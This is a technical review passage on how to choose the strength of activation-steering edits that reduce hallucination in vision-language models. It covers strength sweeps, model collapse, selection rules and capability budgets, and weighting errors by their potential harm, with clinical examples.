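An early result shows how suddenly a model can fail. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, made models pay more attention to the image. Each attention head gives every image token a raw score S, and the method raises that score by α times the average absolute score across the layer's H heads:

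S′ = S + α · (1/H) Σ_h |S_h|

They applied this in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and had it describe 500 COCO images in up to 512 tokens. F1 here covers the objects named in the captions. The recall column is calculated from the published figures, with precision taken as one minus CHAIR_I.

| α | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Object F1 | Implied recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 | 70 |
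| 0.3 | 41.8 | 12.2 | 77.9 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 41.6 | 11.5 | 78.1 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 49.3 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 36.8 | 23 |

Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts CHAIR_S from 25.0 to 1.0 percent, but it also cuts F1 from 76.1 to 49.3, because the captions no longer mention most of the objects in the images. This drop in F1 can't be predicted from the results at 0.3 and 0.4, which are almost the same. Recall has already fallen by about 6 points at 0.5, but a rise in precision offsets most of that loss in F1.

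LLaVA-1.5-13B's F1 drops at the same point, from 77.3 to 57.7. At 0.7, only 2.4 percent of its captions contain an invented object (CHAIR_S), yet 26.3 percent of all object mentions are invented. This could happen if a few captions repeated the same invented object many times. MiniGPT-4 shows no comparable drop in F1 in this range. At 0.7, its CHAIR_S is 14.6 percent, down from 31.8, and its F1 is 67.4, down from 71.1.

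Jiang and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 is more sensitive because it uses 576 image tokens and MiniGPT-4 only 32. The sudden break may also occur partly because attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so raising every image score by δ multiplies the image's weight relative to the text by e^δ. If the image starts with 20 percent of a head's attention, δ = 3 raises its share to 83 percent and δ = 4 to 93 percent, which leaves the head little access to the words the model has just written.

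They used α = 0.5 for both LLaVA-1.5 models, and the CHAIR and F1 scores in that row are identical to the paper's main results, so they probably chose the strength using the same captions they used to report the method's success. The improvement from 0.4 to 0.5 is 16.6 points, which is too large to be luck. The greater risk is that performance collapses at the next strength tested above 0.5, and other images or prompts might cause the collapse at a lower strength. Testing 0.52, 0.54 and so on would show how far the strength can increase before performance collapses.

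### Sweeps on newer models

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, found that general capability declined more gradually on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In each attention head, a matrix determines how strongly one token attends to another. In the middle third of the layers, they split this matrix into separate patterns and multiplied the three strongest by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes those patterns, and raising it above 1 reverses their sign. Above 1, hallucination continued to fall, but MMMU and MME scores dropped.

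They chose α = 1 because it was the smallest setting that reduced hallucination by a statistically reliable amount without reducing capability more than a random edit does. CHAIR_S fell from 31.4 to 28.6 percent, MMMU from 51.6 to 50.8 percent and MME from 2,339 to 2,293. The claim about capability is too favorable for this model, because the random edit lowered MME by only 6 points and the chosen edit lowered it by 46. However, a random edit also lowered MME by 46 points on another model, Pixtral-12B, so a loss of that size is not clear evidence of damage.

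The paper may also have swapped its two CHAIR labels. It reports a CHAIR_I of 65 percent for the unmodified model, more than twice its CHAIR_S, although the captions mention only about 2.5 objects each. If the labels are swapped, the fall from 31.4 to 28.6 percent is in the share of object mentions that are invented, not the share of captions that contain an invented object.

When Tiwari and colleagues edited the early layers, both CHAIR scores fell to zero because the captions contained no recognisable objects. The average number of objects per caption is easy to compute and would reveal this kind of failure at any intervention strength.

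When Stöhr and colleagues varied the steering strength α, the average gain peaked at 2.75 and shrank from 3 upwards. Every model got worse at higher strengths except Gemma3-4B, which was the least accurate without steering. The researchers chose the strength with the highest average gain among those that lowered no model's score by more than 2 points, but they applied this limit only to the spatial questions the method was meant to improve. InternVL3.5-4B later lost up to 3.3 points on general questions from GQA, so a 2-point limit on general ability might have ruled out 2.75.

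Some sweeps show no sudden drop within the tested range. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a sweep of strengths from 0 to 0.5 on Llama-3.2-1B, a text-only model. Accuracy on commonsense and arithmetic questions changed smoothly, rising at first and then starting to decline at 0.5. Because the sweep ends there, it cannot show whether accuracy drops suddenly at higher strengths. Noise alone can also make a sweep on few images look jagged, as it did in REVIS's sweep on 100 images.

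The same model may also need different strengths for different sets of questions. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA-1.6 to decline questions it could not answer from the image. They tested it on two benchmarks, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. Their final settings list two strengths (2 and 5) and two layers (16 and 24), presumably one of each per benchmark. The change of layer may partly explain the difference in strength.

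### Why α cannot be compared between methods

To interpret a strength α, the reader needs to know what it multiplies, such as the length of the direction in simple steering. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales its vectors to length one, but adds them in 30 layers of LLaVA-1.5 at once. The table lists what α multiplies in each method.

| Method | What α multiplies | Strength used |
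|---|---|---|
| Raising attention to the image (*Devils in Middle Layers*) | The average absolute attention score | 0.5 |
| Damping attention patterns (Tiwari and colleagues) | The share of each pattern to remove | 1 |
| Projective steering (Stöhr and colleagues) | A head's deviation from its mean along the direction | 2.75 |
| Shift steering (Stöhr and colleagues' comparison method) | The standard deviation along the direction | 0.1 |
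| *Dr. No* | A combination of six vectors of length one | 2 or 5 |
| *PRISM* | The typical spread of activations along a reference direction | −4 to 8 |
| *Steer Where It Matters* | A vector of length one in each of 30 layers | 0 to 1.5 |

Stöhr and colleagues tested projective and shift steering on the same heads, but chose a strength of 2.75 for projective steering and 0.1 for shift steering, a 27-fold difference. The projective setting multiplies a head's deviation from its mean by 3.75, so it does almost nothing when the head is close to its mean. The shift setting moves every activation by a tenth of a standard deviation.

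The same α can also have very different effects at two sites within one method. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* compares two sites on 500 images, using the same α, threshold and layers. Correcting the residual stream lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 47.4 to 39.6 percent. Correcting only the query, the vector a head uses to decide which tokens to attend to, lowered it to 45.6 percent. Changing the residual stream affects both the choice of tokens and the information that attention passes on.

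The sparse-autoencoder method states the length of the shift as a share of the activation's length, which makes strengths easier to interpret. Equal shares can still have different effects, because the model may be more sensitive in one direction or layer than another. It is better to compare two methods at strengths that cause the same loss of capability and see which one leaves less hallucination.

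### What repeated removal does

Repeated removal changes what α means, because each application multiplies the component along the direction by 1 − α. If the layers in between write nothing back along that direction, k applications turn a starting component c₀ into:

c_k = (1 − α)^k · c₀

The table starts from c₀ = 1 and follows four applications.

| α | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
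| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −3.375 | 5.0625 |

At α = 0.5, four applications leave about 6 percent of the component. Values of α between 1 and 2 shrink the component but flip its sign each time, so 1.5 gives the same result as 0.5 after an even number of applications. Above 2, the component grows with each application. At 2.5, it is about five times its original size after four applications and has its original sign, so an edit meant to remove hallucination could strengthen it.

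Even a weak edit removes nearly everything it targets when it is applied many times. Pang and colleagues edit twice in every layer, or 64 times in a 32-layer model. At α = 0.1, the formula leaves 0.9^64, or about 0.1 percent, of the original amount.

In practice the layers do write back. Suppose each layer adds the same amount w along the direction and one edit follows it:

c_{n+1} = (1 − α)(c_n + w)

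For α between 0 and 2, the component settles at (1 − α)w/α, where c_{n+1} = c_n. This is 9w at α = 0.1, w at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1. Starting from zero, the component would reach 32w after 32 layers without the edit, and about 8.7w with α = 0.1. So a weak edit still leaves a substantial component, contrary to what the simpler formula suggests. Above α = 2, the component grows without limit, as in the simpler formula. Real layers also react to the edit, so w will not stay constant, and measuring the actual effect requires a sweep over α.

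The edit by Tiwari and colleagues also uses the factor 1 − α, but the factor does not compound in this way because each layer has its own attention matrices and the edit changes each matrix once.

### Four rules for choosing a strength

The same sweep of intervention strengths can lead to very different choices. In this hypothetical example, hallucination is the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, and capability is accuracy on an unrelated test.

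| α | Hallucination (%) | Capability (%) | Gain | Loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 69.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 68.5 | 11 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 34 | 66.0 | 16 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 61.0 | 22 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 35.0 | 44 | 35.0 | 9.0 |

Choosing the strength with the **lowest hallucination** gives α = 5, where the model has lost half of its accuracy. In the LLaVA-1.5-7B sweep above, the same rule gives 0.6, the first setting at which the model breaks. The rule is safe only if the sweep stops before the model breaks, and nobody knows that point in advance.

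**The start of the plateau** is the first strength after which the next step reduces hallucination only slightly. If "slightly" means by less than 2 points, this rule selects α = 1, because raising α to 2 lowers hallucination by only one point. The rule keeps the edit small, but it can stop too early if the plateau is temporary. In the LLaVA-1.5-7B sweep, it would stop at 0.3 and miss the large improvement at 0.5. It also doesn't account for capability, which may have fallen before the plateau starts.

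Choosing the strength with the largest **target gain minus control loss** gives α = 4, where the difference is 13. Goyal and Daumé used a similar balance between the target and a related behaviour. The rule's weakness is that it gives equal weight to a point of hallucination and a point of capability. The choice drops to α = 1 if each lost point of capability counts double, and rises to α = 5, where the model is broken, if it counts half. The LLaVA-1.5-7B sweep shows the same risk. With F1 as the control, α = 0.5 scores 27.4, and α = 0.6 still scores 24.6 even though the model has collapsed.

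**Choosing the lowest hallucination within a capability budget** gives α = 3 if the budget allows a loss of up to 5 points. This rule rejects any model that loses more than the limit, however few objects it hallucinates. The result depends on which metric the budget covers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 5-point limit on F1 allows a strength of 0.5, where CHAIR_S is 25.0 percent. The same limit on the implied recall allows only 0.4, where CHAIR_S is 41.6 percent.

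The budget rule is the best default of the four, as long as it sets a separate limit for each important ability. The researcher has to set these limits before seeing the curve, because afterwards they could easily choose limits that allow the strength they prefer.

### PRISM's capability limits

Bonás and colleagues used a strict version of the budget rule to steer models away from harmful tool calls. They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 and discarded any that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than 5 percentage points. They also discarded a strength if it raised any of four failure rates by more than 5 points:

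- malformed output
- answers cut off at the length limit
- tool calls that the software could not interpret
- heavy repetition or unprintable text

They checked for these failures on both harmful requests and legitimate tasks. A version for VLMs could set separate limits for recall, caption length, repetition and each capability test.

From the remaining strengths, they chose the smallest whose improvement was within one standard error of the largest improvement. This avoids a stronger edit when the extra benefit may be noise. In the hypothetical example, suppose the validation set has 100 captions, and 30 of them switch between having a hallucinated object and having none at α = 3. The standard error of the 16-point gain is then about 5.2 points. The 11-point gain at α = 2 is within one standard error of that gain, so this rule selects α = 2 instead of 3.

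For reducing harmful calls, the procedure gave a strength of −4 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.25 for Ministral-3-8B, where the minus sign means steering away from harm. In the final test, harmful calls fell from 69.5 to 42.8 percent of Llama's responses and from 20.6 to 14.6 percent of Ministral's. Accuracy on 914 separate tool tasks fell by 2.5 points for Llama and 0.4 for Ministral, so both models stayed within the permitted loss on data that had not been used to choose the strengths.

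That larger check was needed because the validation set had only 86 tool tasks. A net loss of four answers, or 4.7 points, would pass the 5-point limit. Even if the edit changed no other answers, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the true loss could be as high as 9 points. A limit applied to a small validation set can detect a very large loss, but it cannot guarantee that the true loss is below 5 points.

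If no permitted strength improves the target, the procedure returns zero and leaves the model unedited. This happened with Qwen3.5-9B, which made no harmful calls in 340 validation responses. But those responses covered only 17 scenarios, and in the final test the unedited model made harmful calls in 19 of 800 responses. A strength of zero can therefore mean that the validation data were too easy. If a VLM invents nothing on the validation images, researchers should test it on harder ones before deciding that it needs no intervention.

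## Match the strength to the risk of each kind of error

The selection rules so far count every hallucination equally, whether a model invents a cloud or misreads a medicine label. Pang and colleagues instead divided false statements into obvious and elusive ones, based on how easily people notice them, and computed a separate direction for each type.

### How 40 volunteers sorted the errors

The images came from AMBER. The prompt instructed a VLM to describe every detail, guess at anything unclear and never answer "I don't know", which made mistakes more likely. The resulting dataset pairs short statements with images. Every false statement contains exactly one word that conflicts with its image.

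The researchers recruited 40 native Chinese speakers aged 18 to 60 through social media. Participants had 15 seconds per item to find the wrong word, or to leave the item blank if they saw no error. Five people judged each item.

| People who found the wrong word | Median response time | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Any | Obvious |
| 3 | Up to 12 seconds | Neutral |
| 3 | Over 12 seconds | Elusive |
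| 0 to 2 | Any | Elusive |

For one photo, everyone noticed that the sky was not "cloudless", but only one person in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood. The median response time for the boat was 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted the statement without checking it.

The final dataset has 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive ones and 689 true descriptions, and leaves out the neutral items. Five judgements on each of these 1,259 items would make 6,295, but the paper reports 4,470 responses, so some items, perhaps true descriptions, probably got fewer than five.

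Five people are too few to classify borderline items reliably. If 60 percent of all readers would notice an error, it has a 34 percent chance of being found by at least four of the five and classified as obvious. It has a 32 percent chance of being found by two or fewer and classified as elusive.

Obvious errors also tend to involve invented objects or clear mismatches in the scene, while elusive ones tend to involve materials, small details or local relations. A direction computed from elusive errors may therefore represent errors about attributes rather than errors that are hard to notice.

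### A direction and a strength for each type

In the experiment, the model sees an image and a statement and is asked whether they match. It can answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". For each type of error, Pang and colleagues calculate the difference in average activations between false statements and true descriptions. They do this at every layer and for each formatting token after the question, and each difference is a candidate direction.

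They then remove each candidate in turn on validation data and apply three filters:

- The candidate must not come from the last 10 percent of layers, where edits tend to have larger side effects.
- On true descriptions, the KL divergence between the original and edited answer probabilities must be below 0.1.
- On true descriptions, the average log score for the right answer must fall by less than 0.1.

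Among the candidate directions that pass the filters, the procedure chooses the one whose removal leaves the least hallucination of the matching type. If none passes, it ignores the filters and chooses the best candidate overall. All six chosen directions (two for each of three models) passed. The filters protect only the model's judgements of true descriptions, so a direction could pass and still damage counting or captioning.

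The researchers used 55 percent of the data to compute directions, 20 percent for selection and 25 percent for the final test. The test set therefore contains about 88 obvious errors, 55 elusive ones and 172 true descriptions.

They used the plateau rule to set the strength and kept α below about 1.5, because large values could sharply reduce TextVQA accuracy in a sweep on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | α, obvious direction | α, elusive direction |
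|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The strengths are almost the same for both types of error, and they were chosen without considering the harm an error could cause. The experiment therefore tests whether a direction can suit a type of error, but it does not match the strength to the risk.

### Changes in wrong, right and "Uncertain" answers

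The scores are the average probabilities the model assigns to the three answers, rather than counts of its final answers. Each cell below lists the changes, in percentage points, in the probability of a wrong answer, a right answer and "Uncertain", in that order.

| Model | Direction removed | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | True descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 / +5.8 / +26.3 | −25.0 / +4.7 / +20.3 | −3.3 / −0.6 / +3.9 |
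| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 / +2.5 / +17.1 | −16.7 / +3.2 / +13.5 | −1.3 / −3.7 / +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 / +9.1 / −1.1 | −4.8 / +5.2 / −0.5 | −3.3 / +5.7 / −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 / +17.0 / +0.4 | −15.1 / +14.2 / +0.9 | +2.7 / −1.8 / −0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 / +32.8 / +2.5 | −26.6 / +24.8 / +1.8 | −1.8 / +1.4 / +0.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 / +18.5 / −0.9 | −19.4 / +19.8 / +0.3 | +4.0 / −3.3 / −0.7 |

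The three changes in each cell should add up to zero apart from rounding. In the last row, the changes for elusive errors add up to about 0.6, so the paper probably has the wrong sign on the change in "Uncertain".

Two models can show similar falls in wrong answers but differ in how many of those answers become right and how many become "Uncertain". With the obvious direction removed, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 32.1 points fewer wrong answers on obvious errors, but 26.3 of those points went to "Uncertain" and only 5.8 to right answers. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 gave 35.3 points fewer wrong answers, and 32.8 of those points went to right answers. Pang and colleagues describe the rise in "Uncertain" as limited overall, which does not fit the result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

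The smaller model's caution is at least selective, since "uncertain" answers rose by 20 to 26 points on false statements but by only 3.9 on true ones. This change could be useful if a person checks the uncertain cases. Otherwise, the model has mostly stopped answering questions that it used to get wrong.

Removing the obvious direction also reduced wrong answers on true descriptions in the two larger models. A simple shift towards "No" cannot explain this, because "No" is the wrong answer to a true description. Removing the elusive direction increased wrong answers on true descriptions in both models, so a shift towards "No" may explain part of its benefit.

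### Does each direction suit its own type?

Pang and colleagues conclude that each direction works best on the type of error it came from. But at the strengths they selected, the same direction reduces error more on both types in every model. The table shows how many more points of error the obvious direction removed than the elusive one, so a negative number means the elusive direction did better.

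| Model | On obvious errors | On elusive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +12.5 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −9.4 | −10.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | +17.7 | +7.2 |

The results support the claim only in relative terms. In all three models, the elusive direction does better relative to the obvious direction on elusive errors than on obvious ones, by 4.1, 1.0 and 10.6 points. The paper gives no standard errors, but if the difference between the two directions varied across items with a standard deviation of 25 points, each of these shifts would have a standard error of about 4.3. Only the 10.6-point shift, in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, would then be clearly larger than expected by chance.

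The researchers' sweep over α gives somewhat better support. At strengths where the two directions reduced obvious errors equally, the elusive direction reduced elusive errors more. This comparison is fairer than one between separately chosen strengths, but it is still based on few elusive errors.

They suggest that the obvious direction helps weaker models with basic reasoning, while the elusive direction helps stronger models with harder cases. Three models are too few to test this. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also scores higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the Chinese version of MMBench, but it responds to the two directions more like the smaller Qwen model.

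The directions may also be quite similar. Their cosine similarity increases with depth, and the selected directions come from layers roughly two thirds to four fifths of the way through the models.

### Mixing the two directions

Pang and colleagues also combine the two unit directions with a mixing number λ and scale the result back to length one:

r_mix = norm((1 − λ) r_obvious + λ r_elusive), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

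Setting λ to 0 gives the direction for obvious hallucinations, and setting it to 1 gives the direction for elusive ones. With α fixed at 1, both kinds of hallucination in the two larger models were lowest at intermediate values of λ.

They interpret this as continuous control over which errors remain. If λ worked that way, raising it should reduce elusive errors and increase obvious ones. Instead, both types fell as λ approached the middle of its range, so the mixture seems to be a better direction for both.

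Mixing could help even if the two types shared a single underlying direction s. Suppose each estimate is an equal mix of s and its own random error:

r₁ = (s + e₁)/√2 and r₂ = (s + e₂)/√2

If s, e₁ and e₂ have length one and are at right angles to each other, each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with s. Averaging the estimates reduces the random part, so their normalised average, (2s + e₁ + e₂)/√6, has a similarity of 0.82 with s. Computing one direction from all the false statements together would test this explanation.

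Two examples fit the idea of separate types better. The first is a statement that beige curtains match white pillows. Removing either direction makes LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 reject it, but removing the elusive direction also makes the model flag as questionable the claim that the room conveys a "sense of privacy". The second is a statement that describes a black knit cap as a beret. The model detects this error when the elusive direction is removed, but not when the obvious one is.

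### Effects on general benchmarks

The next table gives accuracy in percent on MMBench_CN, the Chinese version of MMBench, and on TextVQA.

| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Obvious direction removed | Elusive direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMBench_CN | 84.62 | 82.85 (−1.77) | 82.42 (−2.20) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | 84.09 | 83.81 (−0.28) | 83.45 (−0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMBench_CN | 86.84 | 86.65 (−0.19) | 85.33 (−1.51) |
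| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextVQA | 89.74 | 88.18 (−1.56) | 89.13 (−0.61) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | MMBench_CN | 88.32 | 88.67 (+0.35) | 88.27 (−0.05) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | TextVQA | 85.99 | 86.11 (+0.12) | 85.93 (−0.06) |

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 lost almost no ability, although it had the largest gain in correct answers. Both Qwen models lost some ability. A fall of 1.56 points on TextVQA's 5,000 validation questions is about 78 answers, too many to attribute to chance.

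In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the obvious direction did more damage to text reading and the elusive direction did more damage on MMBench_CN, so the less harmful edit depends on the task. The study did not test free descriptions, so it does not show whether either edit shortens captions or makes them mention fewer real objects.

### When the stricter direction is worth its false alarms

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, removing the obvious direction left fewer wrong answers than removing the elusive one on all three kinds of item, so the error rates show no trade-off between the two. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, there is a trade-off. Removing the elusive direction rather than the obvious one leaves the error rate 10.3 points lower on elusive items (15.08 − 4.76) but 6.0 points higher on true descriptions (2.72 + 3.32).

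Suppose that a share p of the statements are false, all of them elusive. Accepting a falsehood costs R times as much as rejecting a truth. The elusive direction has the lower total cost if:

p × 10.32 × R > (1 − p) × 6.04

If 10 percent of statements are false, R must exceed 9 × 6.04 / 10.32, or about 5.3. The next table shows the change in total harm from errors per 1,000 statements compared with the unmodified model. One unit is the harm of rejecting one true statement.

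| Cost of accepting a falsehood (R) | Obvious direction removed | Elusive direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −34.6 | +9.4 |
| 3 | −44.2 | −20.8 |
| 5.3 | −55.1 | −55.4 |
| 10 | −77.5 | −126.3 |

The break-even value of R depends heavily on how common false statements are. R must exceed only 0.6 if half the statements are false, but 58 if 1 percent are. A strength tuned on a balanced test such as POPE could therefore be far too strict for a model that rarely receives false statements.

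The elusive direction is best compared with the obvious direction, which beats the unmodified model at any R. Comparing the elusive direction only with the unmodified model would make it look too attractive, since at 10 percent false statements it beats that model once R exceeds 1.6.

For this model, the choice is mainly about how strict to be, and the type of error hardly affects it. If all the false statements were obvious instead of elusive, the break-even value would be 5.8 instead of 5.3.

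The example ignores the harm from "Uncertain" answers. The elusive direction produces slightly more of them than the obvious one in this model. If each were half as bad as rejecting a truth, the break-even value would rise from 5.3 to 6.0. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where "Uncertain" answers rose by up to 26 points, ignoring that harm could change whether editing the model seems worthwhile at all.

The result is even less certain because there are few elusive items. Assuming the same standard deviation of 25 points, the 10.3-point advantage has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Varying the advantage by two standard errors in either direction would put the break-even value between 3.2 and 15, even without any uncertainty about the true descriptions.

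### Is ease of checking a fair measure of harm?

An error that people overlook is more likely to mislead them, which is why Pang and colleagues regard elusive errors as riskier. But the harm also depends on what happens if someone believes the error:

expected harm = chance of the error × chance that nobody notices it × harm if someone believes it

If a model misidentifies the material of a boat, the error is hard to notice but usually harmless. An error about the colour of a pedestrian light is easy to see, but the few people who miss it could be badly hurt. Suppose the two errors are equally common, 80 percent of people miss the first at a harm of 1, and 20 percent miss the second at a harm of 100. The expected harms are then 0.8 and 20. Ranking the errors by how hard they are to check would put the boat error first, although the error about the light has the higher expected harm.

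In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration define a hallucination as a plausible error and separately ask whether it is impactful or benign. They warn that a device that makes fewer harmful errors could still lead to worse outcomes if its errors are plausible enough to get past the people checking them. They also note that a less plausible error is not necessarily less harmful.

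Ease of checking also depends on the reader. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55 percent accuracy, falling to 44.2 percent in complex clinical cases. A specialist might find some of the same errors obvious. A blind person who relies on a VLM to describe a photo can't easily check any error against the image.

The participants in the experiment knew they were looking for a wrong word. People who use a model to save time are less likely to look for one, so they may overlook even errors labelled obvious. However, someone making an important decision may take longer than the experiment's 15-second limit and catch errors that the participants missed.

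The labels may also become outdated quickly. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) reports errors in 6.5 percent of Gemini-3's caption sentences, compared with 26.5 percent for ShareGPT, an older captioner. But the errors of advanced captioners tend to be harder to detect. A newer model's hallucinations could be mostly elusive, which would make the split between the two types less useful.

### Scoring errors by the harm they could do

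Medical researchers have tried several ways to give dangerous errors more weight. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores the answers of language models to patients' questions by looking for risky phrases, such as instructions to stop a medicine, changes of dose or advice not to see a doctor. The score for an answer x is:

RSHS(x) = Σ w·n / (1 + log(1 + |x|))

Here n is 1 if a phrase appears and 0 otherwise, w is the weight of that phrase, and |x| is the length of the answer in tokens. Doshi set the weights by hand, based on clinical safety and earlier literature. The weights rank phrases by severity but do not estimate actual harm.

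The score distinguished between models that gave different kinds of advice. Across 200 invented questions, 31 percent of answers from FLAN-T5-large, a small text-only model, contained a treatment instruction, and 33.5 percent contained urgent advice. For the smaller FLAN-T5-base, the figures were 2.5 percent and 2 percent.

However, the score does not measure whether the advice is right. Telling someone with chest tightness to go to an emergency room raises it, although that may be the safest answer. The score also falls as answers get longer. With natural logarithms, one phrase of weight 2 scores 0.59 in a 10-token answer and 0.41 in a 50-token answer, even though the instruction is equally dangerous in both. An edit that shortened answers could therefore raise the score without making the advice worse.

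Labelling the harm of each wrong answer in advance avoids these problems. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, did this for 200 text-based radiology questions. One radiologist marked each answer option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and a second independently labelled all the options.

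They then tested 34 language models with different kinds of supporting information. Standard retrieval gave each model one set of passages from a radiology website, while agentic retrieval gave it a report from a multi-step search and reasoning process.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | High-risk errors (%) | High-risk share of all errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting text | 73.5 | 12.0 | 45 |
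| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 40 |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 47 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Agentic retrieval was the more accurate of the two retrieval methods but also produced more high-risk errors. The same could happen with an edit to a VLM that removed many harmless hallucinations but added a few dangerous ones.

Harm labels can have more than two levels. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated wrong medical advice on a World Health Organization scale from no harm to death. *PReMind* (2026), which tests VLMs' advice about hazards in images, calls an answer critical if following it would make death or serious injury likely in that scene, not just conceivable, or would prevent an urgent life-saving action.

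*Tone Matters* (2026) has a language model rate the severity of VLM hallucinations from 1 to 5 by how confident and specific they are, rather than by the harm they could cause. A confident claim about the brand of a cushion would score high on this scale, although it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The share of errors that are harmful also has to be estimated for the intended use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.47 percent of sentences contained a hallucination, and 44 percent of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or care. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a few severe errors, which need to be counted separately.

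### Setting the strength for a particular use

No published VLM study appears to choose the strength of an edit from an explicit estimate of how much harm its errors would do. Some papers use "risk" to mean something other than that harm. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the risk that triggers steering is a score meant to show whether the model is hallucinating. In *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and Yu (2026) use the word for the danger that prompting the model to verify its answer introduces new errors.

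The closest work is on chest X-ray reports. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that affect different clinical errors. They suppressed features that increased errors and strengthened those that reduced them. The table gives the number of significant errors in reports by RadVLM, one of their three models, on 3,314 test images.

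| Error | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The edit made reports more complete but added false findings, so it increased hallucination in the ordinary sense. Even so, the main quality score, GREEN, rose from 27.7 to 28.8 percent. GREEN is the number of correctly reported findings M divided by N, which is M plus the number of significant errors. Recovering a missed finding raises M by one and leaves N unchanged, while any other new error raises N by one. Recovering one finding at the price of k other errors leaves the score unchanged if:

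(M + 1) / (N + k) = M / N, so k = N / M = 1 / GREEN

At a GREEN score of 27.7 percent, k is about 3.6. This is approximate because the published score is an average over reports, but it shows that the metric has a built-in weighting of false findings against recovered ones. The worse the reports, the more false findings one recovered finding can offset in the GREEN score.

The edit added about two other errors for each missed finding it recovered (1,289 against 654), so it is worthwhile only if missing a finding is at least twice as harmful as the average other error. That may be true for a collapsed lung but not for a harmless variation in anatomy. This ratio also depends on the images. On a second dataset, the same settings removed 850 missed findings and reduced total errors by 713.

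Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues suggest that a user who needs fewer false findings could adjust the strength α using local validation data. However, they chose their own strengths by general report quality and did not demonstrate this.

For yes/no questions, moving the decision threshold may be enough. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, steered three chest X-ray VLMs to detect pneumonia. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, steering along a pneumonia direction raised MedGemma's F1 from 0.576 to 0.868. A control direction computed only from affirmative and negative answers did just as well, at 0.873.

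They then used 100 other images to choose a separate threshold for each version of the model. The unsteered MedGemma scored 0.891 and the steered versions scored 0.885 to 0.899, so most of the apparent benefit had come from a poorly chosen threshold. Only one of the three models, NV-Reason, kept a clear gain from the pneumonia directions. Before steering, it gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No", so part of its gain may come from answering in the expected format.

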